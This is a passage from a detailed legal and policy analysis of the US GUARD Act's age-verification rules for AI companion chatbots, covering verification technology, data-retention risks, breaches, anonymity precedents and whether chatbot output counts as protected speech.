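People can also prove something about an ID without showing it. The simplest version uses a mobile driving licence, which a state issues to the holder's phone. According to *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025), the international standard for these licences lets a verifier check whether the holder is over a given age without receiving their birth date. The state's digital signature shows that the answer is genuine.

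An ordinary signature can itself give the holder away. It is a long number, and if the phone presents the same one twice, two companies that compare their records can tell that the same licence was used. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, avoids this:

1. The state checks a person's documents and puts a licence on their phone. It signs the licence with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature.
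2. The companion company asks the phone for proof of age and sends a fresh random number with the request.
3. The phone proves that it holds licence data *m* and a signature *s* such that *s* is the state's valid signature on *m*, and the birth date in *m* is at least 18 years before today. It sends the proof but keeps *m* and *s* to itself.
4. The company checks the proof against the public key. Without a validly signed adult licence, nobody can feasibly produce a proof that passes, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old one.

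The phone makes a new proof of age each time, so companies can't match users by comparing proofs. But each company still learns that the user is over 18 and, in most designs, which authority signed the licence. It also still sees the user's internet address and what they do in their account.

The mobile-licence standard also has an online mode that reveals more. The verifier gets the information directly from the issuing authority during the check, so that authority could learn where people use their licences. Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, adds that even zero-knowledge proofs depend on an earlier identity check, which hackers can target. Users also need a suitable phone and a licence in the right format, and Liu and Scheffler expect some people to need another way to prove their age.

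A mobile driving licence is a government-issued ID, so a proof based on one should satisfy the reported text. EFF says the accepted methods are tied to a real person, and this proof is too, but the companion company does not learn who that person is. The bill permits companies to use such proofs but does not require them to offer any.

### What the bill's data rules allow

The reported text lets companies collect only what is "minimally necessary" to verify that a user is an adult or "maintain compliance" with the Act. If a phone can prove the user's age without sending the licence, a photograph of the licence is arguably more than the minimum. But the bill lists ID first among the accepted methods and does not rank them by privacy, so a court would probably hesitate to penalise a company for asking for ID.

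The encryption rule does not cover stored copies. They are subject only to a general duty to protect them against unauthorised access, which may or may not require encryption.

The GUARD Act's retention rule is looser than those in most state age-check laws. Liu and Scheffler compared the laws of 25 states, which deal mainly with online pornography. Eighteen forbid companies to keep personal information after the check, and five more, including Texas, forbid them to keep it at any time. The GUARD Act lets a company keep the data for as long as reasonably necessary to verify the user or maintain compliance, and sets no fixed time limit.

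Neither version of the bill requires companies to store face scans or government IDs, although the Disruptive Competition Project claims they would have to "constantly collect and store" such data. But neither version clearly stops companies from keeping it for a while. A company that faces a penalty for each violation will want evidence that it checked users' ages. The date, method and result should usually be enough, but a cautious lawyer might advise keeping the images too.

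The periodic re-checks could require companies to collect more data. An adult stays an adult, so a re-check can only catch an earlier mistake or an account that has passed to someone else. A stored birth date can't show who is holding the phone, so the company would need something like a new selfie or a new proof of age that the phone releases only after recognising its owner. The bill doesn't specify how often companies must re-check. Tennessee's age-check law, at the strict end, requires a new check after 60 minutes.

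Both texts allow a company to hire an outside verifier, but they forbid the company to share age-check data with "any other entity" and make no exception for the verifier. Read literally, this ban would prohibit a company from sending its verifier a photograph of a licence it had collected. The reported text's ban also binds the verifier, so even sending the result back to the company could be a violation if the result counts as age-check data.

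A court would probably avoid a reading that made the permission to hire verifiers useless. It could hold that the permission covers whatever the verifier needs to do the job, or that the ban covers the evidence of age but not the result. A company could lower the risk by having users send their documents straight to the verifier, which would return only the word "adult". Congress could remove the problem by adding an exception for service providers, which many privacy laws have.

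The data rules may also miss some of the companies that hold the most information. They bind the companion company and any outside firm it uses under the clause on contracts with verifiers. If an app merely reads an age signal that Apple or Google offers to every developer, a court might decide that the clause does not cover Apple or Google, in which case the bill's limits on keeping and selling the data would not apply to them. The rules also do not cover users' conversations with the chatbot, which may be far more revealing than a birth date. The bill does not address whether police could obtain age-check data with a warrant.

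### What has gone wrong elsewhere

The breach that critics cite most often involved Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), dated October 9, said that about 70,000 users worldwide may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. The attackers had compromised 5CA, an outside customer-service firm, and wanted a ransom. They may also have obtained names, email addresses, IP addresses and messages to support staff. The attackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*.

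Huddleston and Londoño present the case as a result of European age-check mandates and call 5CA Discord's "age verification provider". Discord, however, says that its figure covers users everywhere and that 5CA was a customer-service contractor that used the photos to review appeals about age. The photos therefore seem to have come from people who disputed a decision about their age. This matters for the GUARD Act because a company that estimates ages from faces would need a similar process for the adults it misjudged. If a contractor's reviews counted as age checks, the reported text would put it under the same data rules as the company that hired it, but it could still hold a large batch of IDs while it worked through the appeals.

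Fortune (2026) reported that another of Discord's vendors, Persona, came under scrutiny in February 2026 over how it handled users' information. Techdirt's *Hackers Expose The Massive Surveillance Stack Hiding Inside Your “Age Verification” Check* (2026) argues that mandatory checks create stores of biometric data that "will inevitably be breached". This warning is reasonable for systems that keep such data, but it does not apply to a check that stores nothing.

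The European Union's age verification app was meant to avoid these problems, but it had security flaws. The European Commission's *European age verification app to keep children safe online* (2026) announced on April 15 that the app was ready. Users set it up with a government ID or similar credential, and platforms then receive only a cryptographic proof of age. Within hours of the announcement, security consultant Paul Moore showed that he could bypass the app's protections in under two minutes. Heise's *EU age verification app* reported that the PIN was poorly secured, that resetting a configuration file removed the limit on attempts, and that one click turned off the biometric login. The app also stored photos and biometric data unencrypted on the phone, according to TechRadar's *The EU’s age verification app has a privacy problem*, though the Commission said it had fixed this in a version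 released on April 17.

Huddleston and Londoño write that experts "breached" the EU's age-verification app within two minutes, which could give the impression that they stole people's data. Moore had demonstrated weaknesses in how the app protected data on the phone, which would have helped someone who already had access to the phone. Kiorri (2026) calls the app a prototype in *The EU's age-verification app*. Moore warned that the app would lead to a massive leak, but the reports of his demonstration do not describe one.

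By the end of July Moore had bypassed the app three times, most recently with a browser extension. TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* notes that this latest method does not undermine users' privacy, but it could let someone under age pass as an adult. Moore expects governments to respond by demanding proof of identity too. He may be wrong, but governments would have a reason to do so, because a proof that reveals nothing about its holder is easier to lend to someone else.

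### How many adults would fail a check

EFF says "millions of Americans" lack current government ID, bank accounts or stable access to digital identity systems, but gives no exact figure. Not all of them would be shut out, because the reported text does not require an ID to be current. An expired licence still proves that its holder is an adult, although a verifier might refuse it. Someone whose licence has lapsed could also rely on a bank account they opened with it.

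An adult with no identity document is in a much worse position, because the bank, operating-system and app-store options all depend on one. They might be able to use another form of identification backed by authentic documents, which the bill also accepts. Otherwise they would need a method such as face estimation, and if the estimate was too low, they might have no other way to prove their age.

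The Disruptive Competition Project mentions "high error rates" in age-check technology but gives no numbers. Hanaoka and colleagues at NIST measured the errors of six age-estimation programs on about 11 million photographs from visas, border crossings, immigration applications and arrests. For people aged 18 to 24, the average error ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 years, depending on the program and the type of photograph.

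Companies set a cut-off above the legal age because of errors this large. With a cut-off of 25, anyone who appears younger than 25 needs another form of proof. The table shows the results for the immigration application photographs and the number of adults who would fail if 10 million tried to use a companion. Each range runs from the best program to the worst.

| Cut-off age | Minors who pass | Adults who fail | Failures among 10 million adults |
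|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3.2–45.2% | 4.0–7.5% | 400,000–750,000 |
| 25 | 1.2–22.0% | 8.2–12.2% | 820,000–1.22 million |
| 28 | 0.4–6.6% | 13.7–20.9% | 1.37–2.09 million |
| 31 | 0.1–1.6% | 19.9–30.8% | 1.99–3.08 million |

Most of these failures come from the choice of cut-off. NIST gave each age from 18 to 71 equal weight, and seven of those 54 ages are below 25. A program that estimated every age correctly would therefore fail 13% of adults at a cut-off of 25, slightly more than any of the six did. Better software would keep more minors out, but young adults would still face the second check unless the company also lowered the cut-off.

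The burden falls mainly on young adults. At a cut-off of 25, between 54% and 83% of 20-year-olds would fail, depending on the program. If a companion's users were younger than adults overall, the totals in the table would be too low. Accuracy also varied by sex and region of birth. At the same cut-off, one program passed 84% of 17-year-old men born in West Africa and only 6% of those born in Eastern Europe.

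The software has improved since then. In NIST's May 2026 results, the best program had a false positive rate of 1.7% at a cut-off of 25, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Another program failed to recognise 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men over the legal age as old enough, which NIST (2026) calls the false negative rate. Among 5 million women and 5 million men over the legal age, it would fail to recognise 940,000 as old enough. Biometric Update does not give the cut-off for these rates, so they can't be compared directly with the older figures.

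How many of these adults would be locked out depends on what else the company accepts. Neither text requires it to offer a second method or an appeal. If it offered neither, everyone who failed would lose access. At a cut-off of 25, that would be about 820,000 to 1.22 million people out of 10 million. If it accepted ID as a backup and 5% of those people had no usable document (an illustrative figure), 41,000 to 61,000 adults would still be locked out.

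## Anonymity and the fear of asking

An adult who could easily pass an age check may still not want to take one. This reluctance is central to John Coleman's case against the GUARD Act in *Senate’s Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (RealClearWire, 2026), the syndicated version of his RealClearPolitics article. Coleman is legislative counsel for AI and free expression at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group.

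He argues that age-check mandates force people to disclose who they are before they can get answers, and that many of them will "think twice before asking sensitive questions" as a result. He also says the Supreme Court has repeatedly recognised anonymity as central to free expression. He concludes that people should be able to look for information "without fear of legally required exposure".

Coleman gives two examples of people who might be less willing to consult a chatbot if they had to surrender their privacy first: someone trapped in an abusive relationship, and an employee who faces constant harassment at work and is nervous about asking for advice. He also points out that the Federalist Papers, the essays that argued for ratifying the US Constitution, were signed "Publius".

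The article appeared eight days after the committee vote but mostly describes the bill as introduced. It gives the maximum penalty as $100,000 and quotes a ban on chatbots that "encourage" or "promote" certain speech, although the committee had replaced both provisions. It also says the bill makes Americans create accounts and prove their age, without mentioning that the committee had limited this requirement to AI companions. Coleman writes that minors would be barred from "some" companion systems, but both versions of the bill bar them from all AI companions. Both versions include the frozen accounts and periodic re-checks that Coleman mentions, but the committee's version applies them only to companions.

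The change in the bill's text matters for his examples. Under the introduced text, a woman who wanted to ask any general-purpose chatbot how to get a protective order against her partner would have needed an account and an age check. Under the reported text, she could ask a plain assistant without an account or an age check. She would still need an age check if she confided in a companion chatbot, or if her usual assistant had enough memory and sympathetic enough replies to count as one.

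Coleman's first premise is too broad under either text. A company can confirm that someone is an adult by estimating their age from their face or accepting a cryptographic proof, and neither method has to reveal their name. But companies choose which methods to offer, and the premise is true for users of any company that accepts only a photo of a driving licence.

### The Supreme Court's anonymity cases

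Coleman's appeal to Publius has a precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Talley v. California* (1960). Los Angeles required every handbill to carry the names and addresses of the people who produced it and arranged its distribution. A local court fined a man named Talley $10 over leaflets urging a boycott of businesses that sold goods from manufacturers that discriminated in hiring. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because making people identify themselves would tend to restrict the spread of information. Justice Hugo Black noted that even the Federalist Papers had appeared under fictitious names. The city said it wanted to trace people responsible for fraud and libel, but its ordinance also covered truthful handbills.

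A narrower Ohio law required a name and address on election literature. Margaret McIntyre broke it in 1988 by handing out leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state elections commission fined her $100. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that an author's decision to stay anonymous is part of the freedom of speech, like any other decision about what to leave out. Because the law burdened political speech, Ohio had to show that it was narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest. Ohio failed because it already had specific laws against fraud and libel, and because the name of an unknown private citizen does little to help voters judge a leaflet.

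The U.S. Supreme Court's *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society of New York v. Village of Stratton* (2002) is closer to the GUARD Act because it concerned a step people had to take before they could speak. Stratton, an Ohio village of 278 people, required anyone who went door to door for a cause to get a permit from the mayor's office. Permits were free, and there was no record of the village refusing one, but applicants had to put their name and address on a form that the public could inspect.

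Jehovah's Witnesses challenged the ordinance and won. The Court objected that people who supported unpopular causes would have to give up their anonymity, and that nobody could act on an impulse to urge a neighbour to vote against the mayor, because they would first need the mayor's permission. The permit was also poorly suited to preventing fraud and crime. The Court reasoned that strangers who knock on a door are still anonymous to the person who answers, rejecting a lower court's view that they reveal part of their identity anyway.

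All three laws applied to people trying to persuade others, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned people who wanted to read. Under a 1962 law, the Post Office held unsealed mail from certain countries if officials judged it to be "communist political propaganda", and delivered it only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who published pamphlets, sued after the Post Office detained his copy of the *Peking Review*.

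The Court held that the government could not make people request their mail in writing. It thought the requirement "almost certain to have a deterrent effect", especially on people such as teachers without tenure, who might fear for their jobs. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda*, this was the first case to hold definitively that the First Amendment protects listeners independently of the speaker's rights.

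### Asking a question in private

The cases about handbills and canvassing help Coleman's harassed employee only indirectly, because the employee, unlike Publius, is not writing for readers. The Ohio law in *McIntyre* exempted personal correspondence not copied for general distribution, so the Court did not have to decide whether a state could demand names on private letters. Still, the Court recognised that people may want anonymity because they fear retaliation or ostracism, or because they value their privacy. Those reasons apply at least as well to a private question as to a leaflet.

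*Lamont* fits the employee's situation better, because asking a chatbot about harassment is a way of getting information. FIRE argues in *Same old playbook, new target* that typing a prompt is also protected speech, since the user chooses words to "communicate ideas, seek information, or express thoughts". If courts accept that, the employee would count as both a speaker and a reader.

The government could answer that the postal law was much more threatening. Under that law, officials singled out mail for its political content, labelled it propaganda and made readers tell a government agency that they wanted it. Someone using an AI companion proves their age to a company before asking anything, and the check is the same whatever they go on to discuss.

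The absence of a government register of companion users would not by itself answer the objection. The Post Office had once kept a list of people who asked for communist mail, but it had stopped by the time the Court ruled. The Court still struck down the law, because having to send in the card was enough of a burden.

None of the four laws was meant to keep children away from something, which limits how much the cases support Coleman's argument. In *Watchtower* the Court accepted that some interests, such as protecting ballot initiatives or preventing commercial fraud, may justify a loss of anonymity. The government would argue that protecting children is at least as important. Coleman is right that the Court has repeatedly protected anonymity, but it has never treated it as an absolute right.

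### Who would learn the user's identity

A user can be anonymous to one party and known to another, but Coleman writes about anonymity as if people either have it or lose it. The people in his two examples also have different things to fear.

Neither text requires companies to publish users' names, so the public would learn them mainly through a breach like Discord's. The woman in the abusive relationship is more worried about her partner. An age check would not notify him, but he might find a confirmation email or open the account on a phone they share. If he withheld her driving licence, he could also stop her from passing the check. The employee mainly fears that the employer will find out, but the bill gives employers no access to age-check data.

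Many chatbot users already have accounts linked to a name, an email address or a payment card. For someone who pays by credit card, proving their age may tell the company little that it could not already work out, so Coleman's argument is much weaker for these users.

More careful users may have signed up with an invented name and an email address they use for nothing else, or may use a chatbot that doesn't require an account. They would lose that protection if the company ran a document check. As the lower court in *Watchtower* failed to recognize, someone who has revealed a little about themselves can still have a good deal of anonymity to lose.

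Coleman does not discuss how the freeze on existing accounts would affect people who already use chatbots anonymously. A man who has talked to a companion chatbot about his drinking for two years under a false name would have his account frozen on the day the law takes effect, until he proves he is an adult. If he uploads his licence to the company, it can connect him to two years of conversations he wrote when it did not know who he was. If he refuses, he loses access to them. Neither version of the U.S. Senate's bill gives him a right to download or delete the conversations first. New users are better off because they know how the company has checked them before they decide what to say.

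An outside verifier could reduce this problem. It might see the man's licence but would not need to see his conversations, while the companion company would have the conversations and learn only that he is an adult. Someone would then have to combine the two companies' records to connect his name with what he wrote. If the companion company runs the check itself, it may hold both his licence and his conversations.

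The bill is milder than Stratton's ordinance in that it does not send users' names to the government. But Huddleston and Londoño warn that governments could exploit the precedent to target individuals or censor information. Police can already seek account records from a chatbot company, and a verified name would make those records easier to tie to a person. That could matter a great deal to someone who asks about abortion in a state that has banned it, because they have most reason to fear the state.

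### Evidence on how people react

Coleman does not cite evidence that people would ask fewer questions. EFF similarly predicts on its campaign page that the bill would "chill online speech". A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or reading because they fear exposure or punishment. It is hard to measure because researchers have to count things people did not do.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, all legal to read, before and after the June 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell by more than a quarter within two months, from about 3 million a month to about 2.2 million, and did not quickly recover.

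Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, so some of the decline may have been a return to normal after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. The study is also about fear of government surveillance, and Wikipedia did not ask anyone for ID. The study does make Coleman's second premise more plausible, because people seem to have avoided even encyclopaedia articles when they thought someone might be watching, but it doesn't measure how many people an age check would deter.

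*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) studied age checks on pornography sites directly. It used Google search data to compare states that had passed age-check laws with a weighted mix of states that had not, which served as an estimate of what would have happened without the laws. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, were 51% lower than this estimate. Searches for the largest site that did not comply were 48.1% higher, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, were 23.6% higher.

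The percentages describe changes in search activity, so they do not show that 23.6% of users installed a VPN. Pornhub complied in most of these states by blocking everyone, and a column in the Daily Herald notes that it no longer operates in Texas. Many people who stopped searching for the site had therefore never been offered an age check to refuse. Google's data also cannot separate adults from minors, and the laws were meant to reduce searches by minors.

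Louisiana gives a better idea of what happens when a site actually checks ages. Pornhub stayed open there and let users prove their age through LA Wallet, the state's digital licence app. Its owner, Aylo, said traffic from the state fell by about 80%. Aylo campaigns against this kind of law, and its figure includes minors and people who moved to another site. Even so, the drop was very large for a method that didn't require users to send the site a copy of their licence. A privacy-friendly check may not reassure people who don't understand it or don't believe it is private.

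The same reaction seems less likely among users of AI companions. A person can easily replace one pornography site with another, but someone who has spent a year talking to the same character would lose the character and its memory of them by switching. Many would probably verify their age to keep it. New users have less to lose and might choose a foreign service that ignores the law or run a chatbot on their own computer.

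Under the reported text, they could also lawfully avoid the check by switching to an assistant that is not a companion. That would often be good enough for Coleman's employee, who mainly wants advice, but less so for somebody who wanted company. Under the introduced text, every chatbot covered by the bill would have required a check, so the check would have been harder to avoid and would probably have deterred more people.

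Courts do not always require this sort of evidence. Justice Tom Clark objected in his *Talley* dissent that nothing in the record showed Talley would suffer if he put his name on a leaflet. The majority ruled for Talley anyway, and the Court in *Lamont* inferred the deterrent effect from the nature of the requirement. A challenger to the GUARD Act might likewise persuade a judge that the checks deter some adults. The number of adults deterred would still matter if the judge had to decide whether the law burdened more speech than necessary.

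### Is proof of age an ordinary burden?

Supporters of age checks can reply that adults routinely show a licence to buy alcohol or enter a bar, and few regard it as a threat to their liberty. The U.S. Supreme Court gave this reply some legal support in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that adults "have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification", as SCOTUSblog reported. EFF argues that the Court's reasoning covers only certain sexual material and does not justify age limits in general.

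Justice William Brennan rejected a similar defence in his separate opinion in *Lamont*. The government had argued that returning a card was merely inconvenient, since anyone who did so would get their mail. Brennan answered that the First Amendment protects people from "inhibition as well as prohibition", and that a court cannot excuse an intrusion just because it is small. But the government had not claimed that any large public interest justified the postal law, whereas it would certainly claim one for the GUARD Act.

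Unlike a bar's doorman, who doesn't hear what customers say inside, a companion company may store a record of the age check alongside the user's most private conversations. In *Paxton*, Justice Elena Kagan was concerned that the risk of public exposure would deter adults from visiting lawful sites, according to the Daily Herald.

The strength of this objection depends on how a company runs the check. If the company receives only confirmation that the user is an adult and keeps nothing else, the check is not very different from showing a licence at a bar. But users usually can't see what a company has kept, and the bill sets no fixed deadline for deleting it. Congress could strengthen the comparison by requiring companies to delete the evidence as soon as the check ends and to offer every user at least one method that does not reveal their name.

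## Whether chatbot conversation is protected speech

Every constitutional objection to the GUARD Act's age checks assumes that talking to a chatbot is speech. A bar, by contrast, can ask for proof of age without raising a free-speech question because buying a drink is not speech. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether talking to a chatbot is speech, and the few lower-court decisions that bear on the question are preliminary.

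### Whose speech it would be

A chatbot has no free-speech rights of its own. A Florida federal judge made this point in 2025, citing a 1983 case about Blackie, a cat whose owners asked passers-by for money to hear it talk. The appeals court in that case refused to consider Blackie's free-speech rights because a cat is not a "person" under the Bill of Rights. But the people who build and use chatbots have rights that do not depend on the chatbot having any.

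FIRE says users' right to speak covers the words they type into a chatbot. The First Amendment also protects a diary that nobody else will read, so it should make no difference that a machine answers. This claim is probably the safest, but on its own it does little to support an objection to the bill. Neither version of the bill forbids anyone to write anything, and a user who refuses an age check could write the same words in a notebook, losing only the chatbot's reply.

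Users also have a right to receive information and ideas. In *Lamont*, the Chinese publishers of the *Peking Review* probably had no First Amendment rights to assert, but an American reader still had a right to receive the magazine. Readers can therefore have a right to receive material even when its source has no right to speak. However, people wrote the *Peking Review*, and conveying information does not by itself make something speech, as a thermometer reading shows. A chatbot's reply is much closer to the magazine, since it can argue, explain or console, but no person composed it.

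Developers can claim a right to make editorial choices. Coleman's article for RealClearWire mentions Grok, a chatbot loosely modelled on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and Claude, which has a written "constitution". Character.AI users make some of these choices themselves when they create a character by supplying a name and a description. Someone who invents a detective for strangers to question is doing something like a novelist's work. The editorial claim applies to a given reply only to the extent that someone chose what it says.

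All three claims can succeed even though the chatbot itself has no rights. The right to receive speech matters most to an adult who objects to an age check, and the editorial claim to a company that objects to rules about what its chatbot says.

### The ruling in *Garcia*

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, which Megan Garcia brought after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, had argued that the First Amendment barred all of them because its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. It relied on a long line of cases in which courts dismissed suits blaming media companies for a suicide or a killing, according to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, published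 by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. The company compared talking to a character with playing a video game and with talking to people on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection.

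Conway thought these comparisons were incomplete. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and the player's part in the story. The company had not explained how words communicate ideas in the same way when they are assembled by a large language model, the software that generates a chatbot's replies. She was therefore "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

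Conway left open whether the output is speech. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether the case can continue. Conway could have returned to the speech question once she had evidence.

Several free-speech advocates thought the judge should have decided this question. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling "misses the mark". In a June 2025 brief, EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), another digital-rights group, argued that people express themselves both when they create a model's outputs and when they use them.

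The case ended before an appeals court could decide the question. Conway had dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*), so the rest could have gone to trial. But in January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle this suit and others brought by families (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

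### *Moody* and choices made by machines

Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in the US Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). The Florida and Texas laws in that case limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion set the rule on facial challenges. She also wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. A state that forces the platform to carry posts it would rather exclude interferes with that expression, much as if the state told a newspaper what to print. Kagan did not address whether this also applies to feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online".

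Barrett joined the majority opinion in full but wrote separately about automated choices. If people at a platform decide to exclude a message and write an algorithm to remove it, she reasoned, the algorithm only carries out their choice. She raised doubts, without resolving them, about two other cases. One was an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts they will like. The other was an AI tool that a platform's owners tell to remove "hateful" posts and leave to decide which posts those are. Technology used this way may "attenuate the connection" between the removal and any human judgement, she wrote in a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

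Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the work of the AI tool. That is a reasonable answer to a developer who claims the output as its own editorial expression, because nobody at the company chose what a character would tell Setzer. But the company was relying on its users' right to receive the output, and Barrett's question has little to do with that right. If an AI tool deletes a post that no human has judged hateful, the platform may have expressed nothing, yet the post is still a person's speech, and others may want to read it. Chatbot users can't point to a human author, so Conway's doubt may still be justified, but it needs a different argument about whether words without an author can be speech for the person who reads them.

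### Personalised feeds as a mirror

In August 2026 a federal judge in California took Barrett's doubts further. The state's SB 976 requires platforms to get a parent's consent before giving users they know are minors a feed personalised from their past behaviour or other data about them. Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, asked the court to block the rules on personalised feeds. Judge Edward Davila (2026) denied their request in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*.

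The companies said that a personalised feed conveys a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Davila replied that software predicts what will interest users from their history, so the companies do not decide what is interesting. He called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform shows someone cat videos because its software predicts they will interest that person, not because its executives think cats are good. Davila accepted that moderation such as a ban on hate speech is expressive, because people have judged hate speech to be bad and written a rule against it.

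Techdirt (2026) criticized the ruling, objecting that a few courts have used Barrett's question to deny protection to recommendations even though she never answered it. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, said the ruling harmed both the platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. The ruling may not last, since Davila noted that further evidence could change the outcome. The companies have appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Later in August, Davila refused to suspend the rules during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

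A companion chatbot that tells a lonely man whatever he wants to hear partly reflects its user's preferences, as a feed does, but it produces the words itself, whereas a feed selects videos that other people have made. A developer that writes a policy that its chatbot should be candid, or should never describe suicide methods, also makes the kind of moral judgement that Davila found in the platforms' community rules. His reasoning would therefore protect some of a developer's choices, but probably not replies that a system selects only because it predicts they will keep the user talking.

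Davila also rejected the argument about users' right to receive information, partly because minors could still find the same videos by searching for them. That reasoning applies less well to the GUARD Act. Under the reported text, someone shut out of a companion could ask a plain assistant for similar information, but could not find the same conversation by searching, because a chatbot's replies are generated as the conversation happens.

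### Companions as products

People who want to regulate AI companions often describe them as products instead of speakers. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, called Character.AI a "defective product" in a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns against harmful technology design.

Courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), which Conway cited, an appeals court refused to do so for video games and films that had allegedly led a customer to kill people. But Conway also cited a Florida case, *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which the court treated Lyft's app as a product. The plaintiff had been hit by a Lyft driver and blamed the app for distracting the driver, so the claim did not concern ideas in the app.

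Garcia's complaint contained both kinds of claim. She objected to what the characters had said to her son about sex and suicide, but also to the lack of an age check, the lack of a way to report problems, and features that made the characters seem human, such as writing "Uhm" and showing moving dots as if they were typing. A rule against fake typing dots is easy to defend as product regulation. An age check is harder to defend that way. Under the reported text, a chatbot needs one because it shows affection, engages with emotional disclosures or keeps up a persona, and it would be hard to decide whether a chatbot does those things without reading what it writes.

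In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, Joel Thayer (2026), a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, makes a fuller legal case that chatbots deserve little protection. The institute, a conservative think tank, published the paper three weeks before the committee vote. Thayer points out that the Supreme Court has compared social media to a public square because people use it to debate one another. A chatbot only responds to one person's prompts, so he thinks it is more like an interactive search engine and has a weaker claim to protection. He also compares chatbots to swimming pools. The law can hold landowners responsible for a pool that attracts and injures children, which gives them a reason to fence it. Thayer argues that accounts and age checks would act as a fence for chatbots.

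The public-square argument is insufficient because the First Amendment protects novels, which are not public squares either. Thayer writes that a chatbot is no more a public square than "a child's diary", but a law about what children may write in their diaries would raise a free-speech problem. The search-engine comparison may support treating chatbot conversation as protected speech, since a federal court in New York held in 2014 that a search engine's results were protected. The pool comparison fits features such as the typing dots better than the content of a conversation.

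Thayer treats *Garcia* as a sign of where the law is heading and says Conway allowed it to continue to trial, but the parties had settled three months before he published. His support for age checks does not depend on that case. He also argues that age checks could survive First Amendment scrutiny if a court applied it, and he advises legislators to avoid content-based rules.

FIRE had answered the general argument before Thayer's paper appeared. It says the machine has no rights, and the protection belongs to the developer who designs the chatbot and the user who prompts it. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), written for the *Garcia* case, warns that without this protection the government would have "almost limitless power to regulate" the information that AI systems provide. If a chatbot's output were not speech, Congress might need only a rational reason to stop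 chatbots from criticising a war. Courts therefore have a good reason to protect at least some output, but this does not make every rule about companions unconstitutional, because the government can regulate protected speech if the law passes the applicable constitutional test.

In Techdirt's *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots*, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argues more simply that chatbot output is speech because it consists of words, pictures, music and code, all of which courts already protect. An advantage of this argument is that a judge would not have to trace each sentence to a human decision. But Jung does not really answer Conway's question of why those forms should still count as speech when a machine has produced them.

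### Rules about what chatbots may say

Coleman and Brown object to the bill's criminal offences as well as its age checks. Coleman says the ban on chatbots that "encourage" or "promote" certain protected speech interferes with developers' editorial decisions, and Brown objects to the limits on talk about sex. Both were describing the bill as introduced.

That text applied its suicide and violence offence to conversations with users of any age. A chatbot that argued for assisted dying to a 70-year-old could arguably have "promoted" suicide, although a newspaper columnist is free to make the same argument. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a similarly worded state ban on encouraging or advising suicide, even though the defendant had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court upheld only the ban on assisting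 suicide.

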